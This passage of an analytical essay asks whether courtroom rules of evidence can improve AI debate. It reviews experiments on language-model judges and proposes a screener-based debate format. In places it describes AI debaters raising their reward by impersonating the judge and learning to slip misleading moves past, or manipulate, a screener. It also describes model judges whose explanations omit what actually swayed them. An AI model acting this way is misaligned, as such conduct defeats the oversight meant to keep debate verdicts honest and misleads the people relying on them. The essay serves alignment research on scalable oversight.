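| Disregard the note | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised GPT-4.1's scores both with and without the note, and the note still lowered the score by as much as it did without the warning. The formula used for jurors would miss this because it only compares the score with the note and the warning (4.04) with the two scores in the first row. It would imply that the warning removed about 53% of the note's effect. Detecting the general increase requires a fourth group that receives the instruction but not the item.

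The warning did change how GPT-4.1 used the number. Without a warning, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the new score, but including the note still lowered it. The note contained an attempt number as well as a score, so the experiment cannot show which of the two lowered the new score.

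A second experiment was more encouraging. GPT-4.1 sorted messages from a marketing system into three categories: compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, and prohibited. People had already labelled the messages, so the right answers were known. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for 219 messages, as if it came from an earlier check, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the wrong label.

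The 95% interval for the change under the warning runs from −5.0 to +4.6 percentage points, so a modest effect could remain. Of the messages that GPT-4.1 had sorted correctly without the wrong label, it switched to that label on 7 of 163 with the warning and 17 of 167 without the warning.

The two results may differ because it is easier to check a category against a message than a score against an essay. The professional judges who read forbidden information also seemed to have more trouble with open-ended decisions. But the scoring test used only one task, so the difference could be specific to that task. Neither experiment tested the courtroom situation, in which the factfinder learns a damaging fact about one side and then has to disregard it.

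### Warning the judge about an unreliable record

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested how models checking citations to internet standards responded to a caution about the weight of evidence. Newer standards often replace older ones, so an answer can describe a document accurately and still be wrong to rely on it.

The researchers used 48 documents that a later document had replaced. The judge read an answer citing the old document, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some versions, the judge also read a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the entries from this record, so it listed 24 of the replaced documents as still in force. To measure false alarms, they added 48 correct answers citing documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced, all of which the record listed correctly.

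| What the judge had | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors caught, out of the 24 missing from the record** | | | | |
| Documents only | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Documents and record | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Documents, record and a warning that it was incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |
| **False alarms, out of 48** | | | | |
| Documents only | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
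| Documents and record | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Documents, record and a warning that it was incomplete | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

For three of the judges, the warning restored most of the correct catches, but the false alarms came back too. New Jersey's eyewitness instruction had a similar effect, making mock jurors more sceptical but no more discerning. The three judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, rather than comparing the two. A judge that compared each entry with the documents would have had no reason to raise more false alarms, because the record was right in those cases.

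Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how many entries are missing. With half of the 48 entries gone, it led Gemini to catch 21 more errors and raise six more false alarms. If only two entries had been missing and Gemini had behaved the same way, the warning would have added at most two catches, with about as many false alarms as before.

Rewording the faulty entry to say only that no replacement was recorded did not get the judges to catch the errors again, even though this was true. In most misses, the judge passed the answer without raising any problem. Shah and colleagues later gave the judges a way to report that the record and the documents conflicted. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 errors, and no other judge used it on more than three. At least for Gemini, the original reply format hid some conflicts that the model could report. With only 24 errors per judge, differences between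 the models are uncertain.

### Order, advocacy and emotion in simulated cases

A model that disregards a forbidden remark can still let other irrelevant features of a case affect its verdict. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case had one incriminating passage and one exonerating passage. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10 after reading the passages in one order or the other. In some runs they also rated it after the first passage.

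The order of the passages had a robust effect on GPT-4o's ratings and a weaker one on GPT-5.2's. Giving an intermediate rating could also change the final one, though not in the same way as it did for people. This matters for debate formats in which the judge gives a probability after every round, like the one Michael and colleagues used. Prompts that emphasised legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification did not reliably remove either effect.

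The quality of the advocate should affect a verdict to some extent, since a better advocate may find a better argument. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this effect in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations acted as judge. Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate would have won half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference.

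On average across all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairing, it won between 63% and 91% of the time. These split decisions have no agreed right answer, so the figures do not measure how often the better advocate misled the judge. Some of the advantage came from legal substance. When a model argued against a copy of itself that had read a summary of the real arguments, the copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin.

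Appeals to emotion had less predictable effects. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political outlooks in 500 invented criminal cases. Each simulated juror decided the same case with and without a statement in which the defendant sought sympathy, justified their conduct or expressed remorse. Wu scored each verdict for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

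The statement made verdicts harsher on average in 15 models and more lenient in five. It reduced severity by 0.55 points with Gemini 3 Flash and increased it by 0.59 with Qwen3. Most individual verdicts did not change. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, which is not always a mistake. The results show that a plea for sympathy can backfire, but they do not show whether a model could ignore one, because the prompt told the jurors to consider the statement.

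Some of the changes may also have been random. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts became more lenient in 7.4% of cases and harsher in 7.0%. Such an even split could come from real effects in both directions, or from the model sometimes giving different answers to the same question.

### Beliefs written into the prompt

Jurors might find it easier to follow an instruction to assume something than an instruction to forget something. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* provides evidence on how strongly a prompt can fix a model's assumptions. The paper cites the training work by Wells and colleagues but also reports separate experiments, in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about.

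Human judges chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. The models were more accurate before the debate, and debate did not consistently help them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The researchers then wrote a false belief about the general topic into the judge's prompt. For example, the prompt might include the belief that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, and the judge would then have to choose between two claims about American policy towards them.

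| Judge with a false belief in its prompt | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

These judges were partly following the prompt, which asked them to reason like someone with a mistaken belief. The result suggests that a provisional assumption could affect a model judge strongly, perhaps too strongly. If a screener told the judge to assume that Bob had an honest record, the judge might keep trusting him after Alice showed that he had misquoted a source in the current debate. The more neutral instruction, "assume that you have no information about Bob's record", would leave the judge freer to respond to new evidence.

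Deliberation, which seems to help jurors follow instructions, may not help a panel of identical models. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges changed their answers somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong, though this difference could be due to chance. Deliberation did improve accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models.

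### What a judge's explanation leaves out

A designer could ask the model judge to explain its verdict and check whether it mentions the forbidden item, whereas jurors usually give no reasons. The explanation can omit something that changed the model's decision, so it may not mention the item even if the item affected the verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two answers to a factual question or of two pieces of creative writing, using 100 pairs of each kind. They labelled the texts with invented dates, 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B, all old by the time the study appeared.

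Claude 3 Haiku chose the first piece of creative writing 71 percentage points more often when that piece was labeled with the newer date, but never mentioned the dates in its explanations. GPT-4o favored the newer date by 30 points on factual questions and never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3 mentioned dates in 57% of its explanations on factual questions, but the labels still shifted its choices by 32 points.

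The models also tended to prefer texts labelled as human work to those labelled as a model's work. They mentioned these labels in at most 2% of their explanations.

Nobody had told the judges to ignore the labels, and a date can help a judge tell whether a factual answer is out of date. Using a date to choose between two stories is harder to justify. In both cases, the judges did not reliably mention the labels' influence in their explanations. A debate judge's statement that it gave no weight to Alice's remark about Bob's record is therefore weak evidence that the remark had no effect.

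### A fresh copy that never saw the item

A debate designer can replace a judge that has read an improper remark with one that hasn't, whereas courts compare such a remark to a bell that nobody can unring. Suppose Alice writes that Bob lied in an earlier debate, and the screener catches the sentence only after the judge has read it. The software can delete the sentence and give the rest of the transcript to a fresh copy of the judge, so the designer doesn't have to rely on an instruction to disregard it.

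A second reading by a model usually costs little. The nearest equivalent in court is a mistrial followed by a second trial with new jurors, which is slow and expensive.

The first copy's verdict must also be removed. Suttle and Lillis asked models to decide cases without arguments, then showed each model an argument for the opposite result, once in a new prompt and once in a conversation that included its first decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, changed its decision 11% of the time in the new prompt and 55% of the time in the conversation. GPT-5.1, at its low reasoning setting, changed its decision more often in the new prompt (19%) than in the conversation (6%). Asking the original judge to reconsider without the remark can therefore give a different result from asking a fresh copy.

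Deleting one sentence may leave traces of it elsewhere. If Bob replied, "I have never lied in a debate", a fresh judge could guess what Alice had said. The software would have to either remove that reply and any question from the judge that refers to it, or let the debaters continue from just before the remark. But a complete restart would give a losing debater a reason to break the rules in the hope of a better second attempt.

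Separate copies could also replace some limiting instructions. In a case like *Bruton*, one copy of a model judge could read Evans's confession and decide whether he was guilty, while another decided Bruton's case without reading it. The method is harder to apply when the permitted and forbidden uses of the evidence bear on the same question, as when a conviction may count against a witness's truthfulness but not as evidence of a tendency to commit crimes. One copy could read the conviction and rate the witness's reliability, and another could decide the case using only that rating. The rating would still reflect any mistake the first copy made about how much the conviction matters.

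A fresh copy helps only with material that the software can identify and remove, so it does little against a manipulative style that runs through a whole speech.

### Measuring an item's effect with paired runs

A jury decides a case once, so nobody can find out what the same jurors would have decided without a particular piece of evidence. A designer can run the same debate before a model judge with and without that evidence and compare the results.

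Suppose the judge gives Bob's answer an average probability of 70% over 20 runs without Alice's remark and 55% over 20 runs with it. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/20), or about 3 points. A 15-point drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily produce a 4-point drop.

Comparing just two runs can mislead. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides in each case and found that between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. They attributed the changes to the order because the judges were mostly consistent when they decided the same case repeatedly without arguments. But either run can depart from a judge's usual answer, so two runs can disagree more often than one run departs from that answer. If a judge gives its usual answer a share p of the time, two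 runs under identical conditions can disagree up to 2p(1 − p) of the time.

| Judge | Usual answer when repeated | Most disagreement expected by chance | Verdicts changed by reversing the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning allowance | 97% | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 89% | 20% | 14% |

Order clearly seems to have affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5.1's changes could all be random. The comparison is rough because a judge may be less consistent when it has two opposing arguments to weigh. Repeating each version several times would show whether the changes came from order or chance.

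Repeating one debate does not show whether the effect holds in others. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran each prompt 100 times at each of four randomness settings, but they based their uncertainty estimates on the 20 tasks, not the total number of runs. To learn how a judge responds to attacks on an opponent's record, a designer needs many debates containing such attacks, as well as repeated runs of each.

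Paired runs can also test an instruction to disregard a remark. The judge would read each debate in four versions: with neither the remark nor the instruction, with only the remark, with only the instruction, and with both. If the remark lowers the probability of Bob's answer by 15 percentage points without the instruction and by 5 with it, the instruction has removed two-thirds of the effect. The instruction-only version prevents the mistake that a three-group comparison would lead to with GPT-4.1's scores.

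A forbidden remark may have little effect on a judge because the judge has trouble telling arguments apart, rather than because it obeyed the instruction to ignore the remark. GPT-5-nano, at its minimal reasoning setting, seems to have had this problem. It was one of the judges least swayed by the quality of the advocates in the legal cases, but it changed 58% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Before concluding that a judge ignored a forbidden remark, a designer should remove a piece of strong, proper evidence from the same debate and check that this affects the verdict.

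## Whether the reasons for the rules carry over to AI debate

Paired runs could show whether a given rule improves a given judge's verdicts. Without such tests, the case for borrowing rests on an argument with four premises:

- Lawmakers designed the rules of evidence to make verdicts more accurate.
- Long use has improved the rules.
- The rules correct weaknesses that debate judges share with jurors.
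- Designers can make AI debaters obey the rules.

Each premise may hold for some rules and fail for others.

### Whether the rules serve accuracy

Under Rule 102, courts should interpret the rules to promote "ascertaining the truth and securing a just determination". A reader of O'Keefe's post on the Effective Altruism Forum was not convinced that the rules had developed towards that goal. The reader expected the rules to have become better at serving the legal system's purposes, but thought those purposes had a complicated relationship with truth. The people who changed the rules could also have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions.

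O'Keefe replied that a concern for truth explains most of the rules, and that the legal system mostly pursues its other goals through other laws, such as time limits on bringing a case. He accepted that privileges are an exception, but pointed out that courts interpret them narrowly because they obstruct the truth.

Like privileges, some other rules have another purpose. *Binding Hercules* (Wittlin, 2023) sorts the purposes of the rules into four groups: policy goals outside the trial, control over how factfinders reason, restraint of the parties, and saving time. Suppose the hospital's director told its lawyer that staff had known about the pump's fault for months. Attorney–client privilege would keep that conversation from the jury, however conclusive it was. The law accepts some wrong verdicts so that clients will talk openly to their lawyers.

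Courts also exclude some accurate evidence because the police broke the law to get it. Thaman's *Balancing Truth Against Human Rights* treats this as a balance between finding the truth and respecting human rights. In some cases, such as statements obtained by torture, the law has already struck the balance, so the trial judge must exclude the evidence. Excluding those statements also helps accuracy, because people under torture will say whatever makes it stop. Excluding drugs found in an illegal search doesn't help accuracy, because the drugs are no less real for having been found illegally.

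The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico argued in *Character Evidence and the Object of Trial* (2001) that the ban on character evidence makes more sense as a way of influencing what people do outside court than as a way of protecting accuracy. The threat of a trial deters a crime only to the extent that committing it makes punishment more likely. Suppose a man with a record of robbery expects to stand trial for the next local robbery whether or not he commits it. These invented figures show his chance of conviction.

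| | If he commits the robbery | If he does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury does not hear about his record | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Jury hears about his record | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

If nine in ten defendants with a criminal record are guilty, telling juries about the record raises the share of correct verdicts from 63.5% to 78%. But it also gives someone with a record less reason to stay honest, because they face a 40% chance of conviction even if they commit no crime. Excluding the record therefore makes verdicts less accurate but strengthens deterrence.

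*Truth, Reason, Justice, and Evidence Law* (Fisher, 2023) uses the ban on character evidence to compare several theories of evidence law, and the ban fits more than one of them. It could make verdicts more accurate, or save the expense of arguing about events that nobody is on trial for. The ban is therefore poor evidence that information about character misleads juries.

Rules with other purposes may still be useful in AI debate. Attorney–client privilege has no obvious role, since the debaters have no clients. But rules that influence conduct may matter more than in court, because the debate judge's verdict directly trains the debaters. If the judge holds Bob's record against him, he gets less reward for arguing honestly in the current debate. Similarly, if Alice used software tools to break into the manufacturer's server and get a genuine test report, a judge who accepted the report might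 reach the right answer, but the reward would train Alice to break into more servers.

### Whether long use has improved the rules

People improve a practice through experience when they can see its results. A trial judge who admits doubtful evidence sees which side wins but seldom learns which side was right. DNA tests have cleared some convicted prisoners, but those cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Most of the experience behind the rules therefore concerns what persuades juries and what lawyers complain about.

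Courts have kept some rules for a long time before deciding they were mistakes. According to Goode (2024), the Federal Rules ended several old restrictions when Congress enacted them about fifty years ago. One was the voucher rule, which stopped lawyers from attacking the credibility of witnesses they had called themselves. Another was the Dead Man's Rule, which generally stopped people with a claim against a dead person's estate from testifying about their dealings with that person. Goode would also abolish the ban on character evidence in civil cases, arguing that it often keeps out evidence jurors should hear. Sevier (2019) complains that defenders of the ban have no empirical proof that jurors would overvalue such evidence.

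The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made a more sweeping attack in the early nineteenth century. He thought courts should settle facts the way people do in daily life, by considering all relevant evidence and applying common sense. Lawyers call this free proof. Fisher explains that its supporters and opponents both want accurate verdicts but make different empirical assumptions. Supporters assume that more evidence brings a factfinder closer to the truth. Opponents reply that the evidence comes from parties with unequal resources and information, who present it in whatever way suits them.

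For centuries, courts in continental Europe followed rules that fixed the value of different kinds of evidence, and a conviction for a serious crime typically required two eyewitnesses or a confession. Damaška's *Evaluation of Evidence* describes how the French revolutionary idea of free evaluation challenged this system. Continental courts now mostly let factfinders decide how much each piece of evidence is worth. According to *Civil Law Approaches to Proof* (2016), Damaška believes that common-law countries also prefer free proof in principle, though they have more exceptions to it.

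If exclusionary rules greatly improved accuracy, courts with few such rules should make more mistakes. Nobody can make that comparison properly, because the true answers are unknown and the systems differ in too many other ways. For example, continental courts rely more on professional judges, who usually lead the questioning and explain their decisions in writing. Those judges may also be overconfident. *General characteristics of evidence procedures* reports that Károly Bárd sees "arrogance" in the continental assumption that judges learn to find facts through their training and need few formal rules.

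The best defence of the premise is that courts can learn which tricks lawyers use without learning which side was right. Lawyers objected to questions that assume disputed facts because other lawyers kept asking them, and anyone can see that such a question traps an honest witness as easily as a dishonest one. The rules are therefore a useful list of tricks to look for, but much weaker evidence that exclusion is the right remedy or that the rules draw the line in the right place.

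### Whether debate judges share jurors' weaknesses

The orthodox explanation for rules of evidence, according to Dufraimont's *Evidence Law and the Jury*, is that courts need them because jurors are untrained. James Bradley Thayer, a nineteenth-century scholar, called evidence law "the child of the jury system". If the explanation is right, the rules may be of little use to a debate judge who is an expert or a language model.

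Schauer (2006), in *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law*, argued that the rules do not depend on juries. Many trial judges relax them when deciding a case alone because they assume they can weigh doubtful evidence properly. Schauer replied that judges often have the same cognitive failings as jurors and, like other professionals, overestimate their own abilities. A rule that protects jurors from an ordinary human error should therefore protect judges too. Other reasons for the rules, such as the hearsay ban's incentive to find better witnesses, do not depend on anyone's errors.

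Steiner-Dillon (2019), in *Epistemic Exceptionalism*, criticises courts for exempting judges from rules that guard against these errors. The text of Rule 403 covers trials without juries, and only one of the dangers it lists mentions a jury. Yet in *Schultz v. Butcher*, a boating accident case, an appeal court threw out a judgment because the trial judge had used Rule 403 to exclude evidence that a defendant had been drinking. The court reasoned that a judge who can identify an improper inference can also ignore it. Courts have made similar assumptions about character evidence and prior convictions under Rules 404 and 609.

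The experiments on professional judges give Schauer some support, since the judges often failed to disregard forbidden information. Wittlin adds that judges show anchoring and hindsight bias much as other people do, though in one study they gave character evidence less weight than laypeople did. She also notes that most of the research tests whether judges can disregard evidence, not whether they overvalue it. Only evidence that they overvalue it would show that excluding it makes their verdicts more accurate. *On the Supposed Expertise of Judges in Evaluating Evidence*, a reply to Schauer, agrees with him that few studies compare judges with jurors.

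Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Which Evidence Law?*, accepts that some rules should bind judges but argues that each must be justified separately. The burden of proof plainly applies to a judge sitting alone. The case for a hearsay ban is less clear, because a judge can tell the lawyers to bring better witnesses, while jurors have much less opportunity to do so. The rules on experts are hard to apply, because a judge has to hear much of an expert's evidence to decide whether to exclude it.

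A second judge could make these rulings, but Sinnott-Armstrong thinks courts are too overburdened to provide one. Steiner-Dillon suggests using one anyway, and Wittlin would do so only for the most harmful evidence, using the junior judges who already assist federal trial judges. The objection about overburdened courts is weaker in AI debate, where the screener can be another copy of a model.

If Schauer is right, the rules suit human debate judges, even experts. His argument does not extend to language models, because it concerns errors that people share. Models have some of the same weaknesses, such as a tendency to follow an earlier score, but also others no court has had to deal with. In the Google DeepMind study, Alice raised her reward by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge. No rule of evidence covers that, since no juror would mistake a lawyer's words for their own. Designers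 therefore have to test a model judge for weaknesses before deciding which rules it needs.

Another argument for treating judges differently from jurors is that judges give written reasons, which let an appeal court check how they used the evidence. Jurors give no reasons, so courts control what they hear. An AI judge can also write reasons, but they may omit what influenced its verdict. In this respect it is more like a jury, which is a reason to control what it reads.

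### Whether debaters will obey the rules

Lawyers who break the rules risk losing the trust of judges and other lawyers as well as a ruling. Trial lawyers often appear before the same judges for years, so a lawyer who misleads a judge may need that judge's trust later. Many also care about their reputation among other lawyers, who may be on the other side of their next case. These pressures discourage some conduct that no specific rule forbids.

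Unlike a lawyer, an AI debater has no career to protect. If its reward depends only on winning and on avoiding detected violations, training favours any persuasive move that the rules don't prohibit. Suppose there are 20 kinds of misleading move, an untrained debater uses them equally often, and a screener recognises 19. At first the screener catches 95% of misleading moves. If the debater then learns to use only the remaining kind, the screener catches none, although it can still recognise the other 19. A screener's accuracy before the debater is trained is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

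The rules may still be worthwhile because they force the debater to use a weaker misleading move. Suppose the best misleading move would raise a debater's chance of winning an even debate from 50% to 65%, while the best one that the screener misses would raise it to 58%. The rules would then cut the advantage from 15 percentage points to 8. They would achieve nothing if the debater could get a move past the screener that worked as well as the blocked ones.

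Broader rules leave fewer gaps but are harder to apply. If a rule forbids any mention of an earlier debate, Alice can still write, "Anyone familiar with Bob will know what his assurances are worth." A standard like Rule 403 would cover this insinuation, but the screener would have to decide whether the sentence is unfair. Alice would gain by wording the insinuation to get past the screener, so training could teach her to manipulate the screener as well as the judge.

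Designers have some advantages over courts. Software can examine every sentence of every debate and penalise every violation it finds. Designers can close a gap in the rules between one training run and the next, while the proposed change to Rule 609 would take more than a year to go from the committee's report to the courtroom. They can also reward the opponent, Bob, for reporting real violations and penalise him for false reports, which gives him a reason to look for moves that the screener misses.

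These advantages may not be enough if the debaters find new tactics faster than designers notice them. A model in training may go through thousands of debates before anyone reads a sample of its arguments.

### Rules for a judge who never misjudges evidence

In the likelihood-ratio example, a judge who weighed evidence correctly never gained from excluding it. That assumed that considering evidence costs nothing. The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner, whose model Fisher describes, recommended choosing the amount of evidence x that minimises

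C(x) = p(x)S + c(x),

where p(x) is the chance of a mistake after considering that much evidence, S is the harm a mistake would do, and c(x) is the cost of obtaining and considering the evidence. Suppose a wrong answer about the pump would cost the hospital $10,000. Another test report would lower the chance of a mistake from 10% to 9.8%, which is worth $20. If an expert judge needs $50 worth of time to read it, the judge should decide without it.

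When the judge can consider only a limited amount, it also matters who speaks, in what order, and what counts as a good reply. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) shows this with a small model that does not require anyone to be irrational.

Suppose there are five test reports on the pump. Each favours either Alice, who argues that the pump is faulty, or Bob, who argues that it is safe, and whoever has at least three reports in their favour is right. Alice and Bob have read all five, but the judge has time to read only two. Each debater can show only genuine reports that favour their own side. The 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of reports are equally likely, so we can score a debate format by how many of them lead to the wrong verdict.

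| Debate format | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Only Alice shows reports, and any two win | 10 |
| Both sides show one report at the same time, under the best rule for picking a winner | 5 |
| Only Alice shows reports, and she wins with two from reports 1, 2 and 3, or with both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Alice shows one report and Bob answers with one, under the best rule for picking a winner | 3 |

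In the first format, Alice wins wrongly whenever exactly two reports favour her, which can happen in ten ways. The third format splits the reports into two groups and requires Alice's two reports to come from the same group. If three or more reports favour her, at least two must be in the same group, so she never loses wrongly. If only two favour her, they are in the same group in four of the ten cases. This stricter rule about which pairs count removes six of the ten mistakes, and the judge still reads two reports.

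The format with three mistakes uses a less obvious rule.

| Report Alice shows | Reports that let Bob win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Report 3 is not a good enough answer to report 1, even though all the reports are equally informative. If Alice shows report 1 and Bob answers with report 3, the judge can infer that report 2 also favours Alice, because Bob would have won by showing it. Two reports now favour Alice, and she needs only one of the remaining two, so she is right with probability 0.75. The format works because the judge also learns from the report Bob did not show.

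People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students how they would argue that education had improved in most capitals, after an opponent showed that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students could respond with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City, but only one of them. Half chose Manila, the nearest to Bangkok. When the opponent's evidence was about Amsterdam instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Distance has no bearing on whether education improved in most capitals, but a debater who answers Bangkok with Brussels may seem to admit that evidence from Manila would not have helped.

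Announcing a rule can help even a perfectly rational judge. Glazer and Rubinstein show that nobody gains by departing from the best rule if everyone expects the others to follow it. But the same is true of other patterns. In a more natural one, Alice shows the first report in her favour and Bob answers with the next one in his, which leads to seven mistakes instead of three. Rational debaters and judges could settle into either, so it matters which one the designer tells them to expect.

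This justification supports rules about order, length and relevant replies more than it supports the bans on hearsay or character evidence. It also depends on a simple problem with a known number of equally important reports. The best rules may be hard to explain to a human judge. When Glazer and Rubinstein allowed only rules for replies that sort the five capitals into "Far East" and "not Far East", the best one led to seven mistakes. Software could apply the more complicated rule in the table, but that rule relies on arguments being numbered from 1 to 5, and real arguments have no such numbering.

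Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a format that avoids all mistakes by letting Alice make claims without proving them. Alice names three reports that she says favour her, and Bob wins only if he can show that one of them favours him, so the judge reads at most one report. If Alice is right, she can name three that Bob cannot refute. If she is wrong, at least one of any three she names must favour Bob.

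This is close to the original idea of AI debate, in which one debater makes a large claim and the other picks out the part that is false. If Alice had to cite a source for each of her three claims, the judge would need to read three reports instead of one. But the format depends on Bob's knowledge. If he cannot tell which of her claims is false, Alice can win by naming any three reports.

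## A debate format built from the rules, and how to test it

The format below combines the rules from the earlier sections in a single debate. It is an invented illustration that no one has built or tested.

### One possible format

Each turn Alice or Bob writes goes first to a screener, a separate model that is given the question, the rules and both sides' sources, but not the right answer. The debate judge reads only what the screener releases.

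| Rule | Where it acts | Who may object | Who rules | What the debate judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks on the opponent's record in other debates | Screener and training penalty | Opponent or screener | Screener | The turn without the attack |
| No vivid detail about an undisputed point | Screener | Opponent, who must concede the point | Screener | A plain sentence recording the concession |
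| Factual claims need a source, and quotations must be exact | Screener, using software | Opponent or screener | Software checks the wording, and the screener checks that the source supports the claim | The claim with its source, or nothing |
| No misleading partial quotation | Screener | Opponent, who marks the missing passage | Screener | The quotation with the passage attached |
| No question may assume an unsupported fact | Screener | The debater under questioning, or the screener | Screener | The repaired question and its answer |
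| No new facts, vouching or emotional appeals in closing | Screener and training penalty | Opponent or screener | Screener | The closing without the remark |
| Choose the more probable answer, and check each quotation against its context | Instruction before and after the debate | Nobody | The designer, in advance | The instruction |

The first rule covers only the debaters, not the people and publications they cite.

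The judge knows from the start that the screener may edit either side, but individual cuts are unmarked because a visible gap would lead the judge to guess what was removed. If a forbidden sentence gets through, a fresh copy that hasn't seen it can replace a model judge. A human judge would be told to disregard the sentence and why it is unreliable.

### A short debate under the rules

Suppose the question is whether the Millbrook reservoir fell below half its capacity in 2023. Alice says it did, and she is right. The debaters have read several hundred pages of records, and the judge has read none of them.

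Alice links to the daily readings, which reached a low of 4.7 million cubic metres on 12 September, and to an engineering report that gives the capacity as 9.8 million. Bob quotes a statement in the water company's annual report that the reservoir never fell below 52% of capacity. He adds that Alice misread a rainfall table in an earlier debate.

Alice marks a footnote in the annual report, and the software attaches it to Bob's quotation. According to the footnote, the company still calculates percentages from the capacity before engineers raised the dam, which was 9.0 million cubic metres. Bob then questions an earlier copy of Alice, and both sides give their closing arguments.

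| What the debater wrote | Ruling | What the debate judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Bob: "Alice misread a rainfall table in an earlier debate." | Excluded as an attack on her record | Bob's turn without that sentence |
| Bob's question: "Why did you use the capacity from an expansion that nobody finished?" | Repaired, because no source shows that the work was unfinished | "Had the expansion finished by September 2023?", with the copy's answer and a link to the completion certificate from 2019 |
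| Alice's closing: "I have checked every reading and I am certain." | Struck as vouching | Her closing without that sentence |

The judge can now settle the question by division. The lowest reading was 48% of the present capacity (4.7/9.8) and 52% of the old capacity (4.7/9.0). Both percentages are correct, but Alice's is the relevant one.

The footnote contributed more to the verdict than any of the three rulings. The rulings only removed reasons for favouring one side that were unrelated to the reservoir. The last ruling went against the debater who was right, but it removed nothing the judge needed.

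### When the screener is wrong

The screener could also have rejected the request for the footnote as excessive, leaving the judge with two official-looking percentages and no way to reconcile them. Alice's case needed three statements: the lowest reading, the present capacity and the explanation of Bob's figure. If the screener wrongly strikes 5% of proper statements, independently, the probability that all three remain is 0.95³, or about 86%.

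Suppose the judge chooses Alice 80% of the time when all three survive and 40% of the time otherwise. Her chance of winning falls from 80% to 74.3%, a loss of 5.7 percentage points. The manipulative styles that Liu and colleagues tested shifted verdicts by 8.6 points. A rule that halved such a shift would give back 4.3 points to an honest debater whose opponent manipulated. That is less than the 5.7 points lost, so a screener this inaccurate would do more harm than good even if every dishonest opponent manipulated.

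Bob needed only one statement, the company's figure of 52%, and it survives 95% of the time. An equal error rate for each statement therefore favours the side with the simpler case. An honest debater often needs several steps to explain why a simple claim is wrong.

The screener may also wrongly strike one debater's statements more often than the other's. If each side needs three statements and the screener wrongly strikes 10% of Alice's and 5% of Bob's, Alice's case survives intact 73% of the time and Bob's 86%. This could happen if the screener misclassifies criticism of a source as an attack on character, or if it favors one answer and judges the other side more harshly. To check for such a bias, a designer can have people review the strikes in debates with known answers and count only the wrongful ones, because a dishonest debater may break the rules more often and deserve more strikes.

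Letting debaters rewrite a struck statement once would reduce the damage. If the two rulings were independent, the screener would wrongly strike both versions only 0.25% of the time, and all three of Alice's statements would survive 99% of the time. But a screener that misreads a statement will probably misread a paraphrase too. A second attempt also helps a dishonest debater. If the screener catches 90% of misleading statements and its rulings are independent, the debater gets one through 10% of the time with a single attempt and 19% with two.

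### Objections as obstruction

Bob can exploit the screener's mistakes by objecting to everything. Suppose he makes baseless objections to each of Alice's three statements on five grounds, and the screener sustains 2% of such objections. If the rulings are independent, all three statements survive the 15 objections with probability 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%.

A small penalty for overruled objections would discourage this. In the example above, removing one of Alice's statements raises Bob's chance of winning by 40 percentage points. A baseless objection succeeds 2% of the time, so it gains him about 0.8 points on average. If each overruled objection reduces his reward by the equivalent of one point of winning chance, the average penalty is 0.98 points, which is more than he gains, so he should stop.

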